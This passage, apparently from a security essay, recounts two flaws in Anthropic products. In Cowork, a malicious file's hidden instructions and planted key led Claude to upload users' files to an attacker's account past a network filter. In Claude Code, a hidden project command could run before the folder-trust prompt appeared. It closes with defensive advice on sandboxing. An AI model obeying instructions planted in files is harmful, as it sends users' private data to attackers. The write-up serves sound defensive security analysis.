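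Cowork had this kind of failure. Its network limit allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers because the product can't work without them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could contain hidden instructions and the attacker's key to an Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The limit checked only where the data was going, so it allowed the upload. Anthropic now also checks that each request carries the key issued to that session.

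Claude Code had a similar gap in its first line of defense, a prompt that asks users whether they trust a new folder before it starts working there. Until early 2026, it read some of the folder's settings before showing the prompt. An attacker could therefore hide a command in a project, and it would run on the machine of anyone who opened the project to review it, before they saw the prompt.

In both cases the weak part was a component Anthropic had written itself, while the standard sandboxing tools underneath held up. Attackers had tested those tools for years, and few firms can test their own filters as thoroughly. A firm that can maintain only one layer properly would usually be better off with a standard container that holds no long-lived keys than with several home-made filters that nobody has time to test against attacks.
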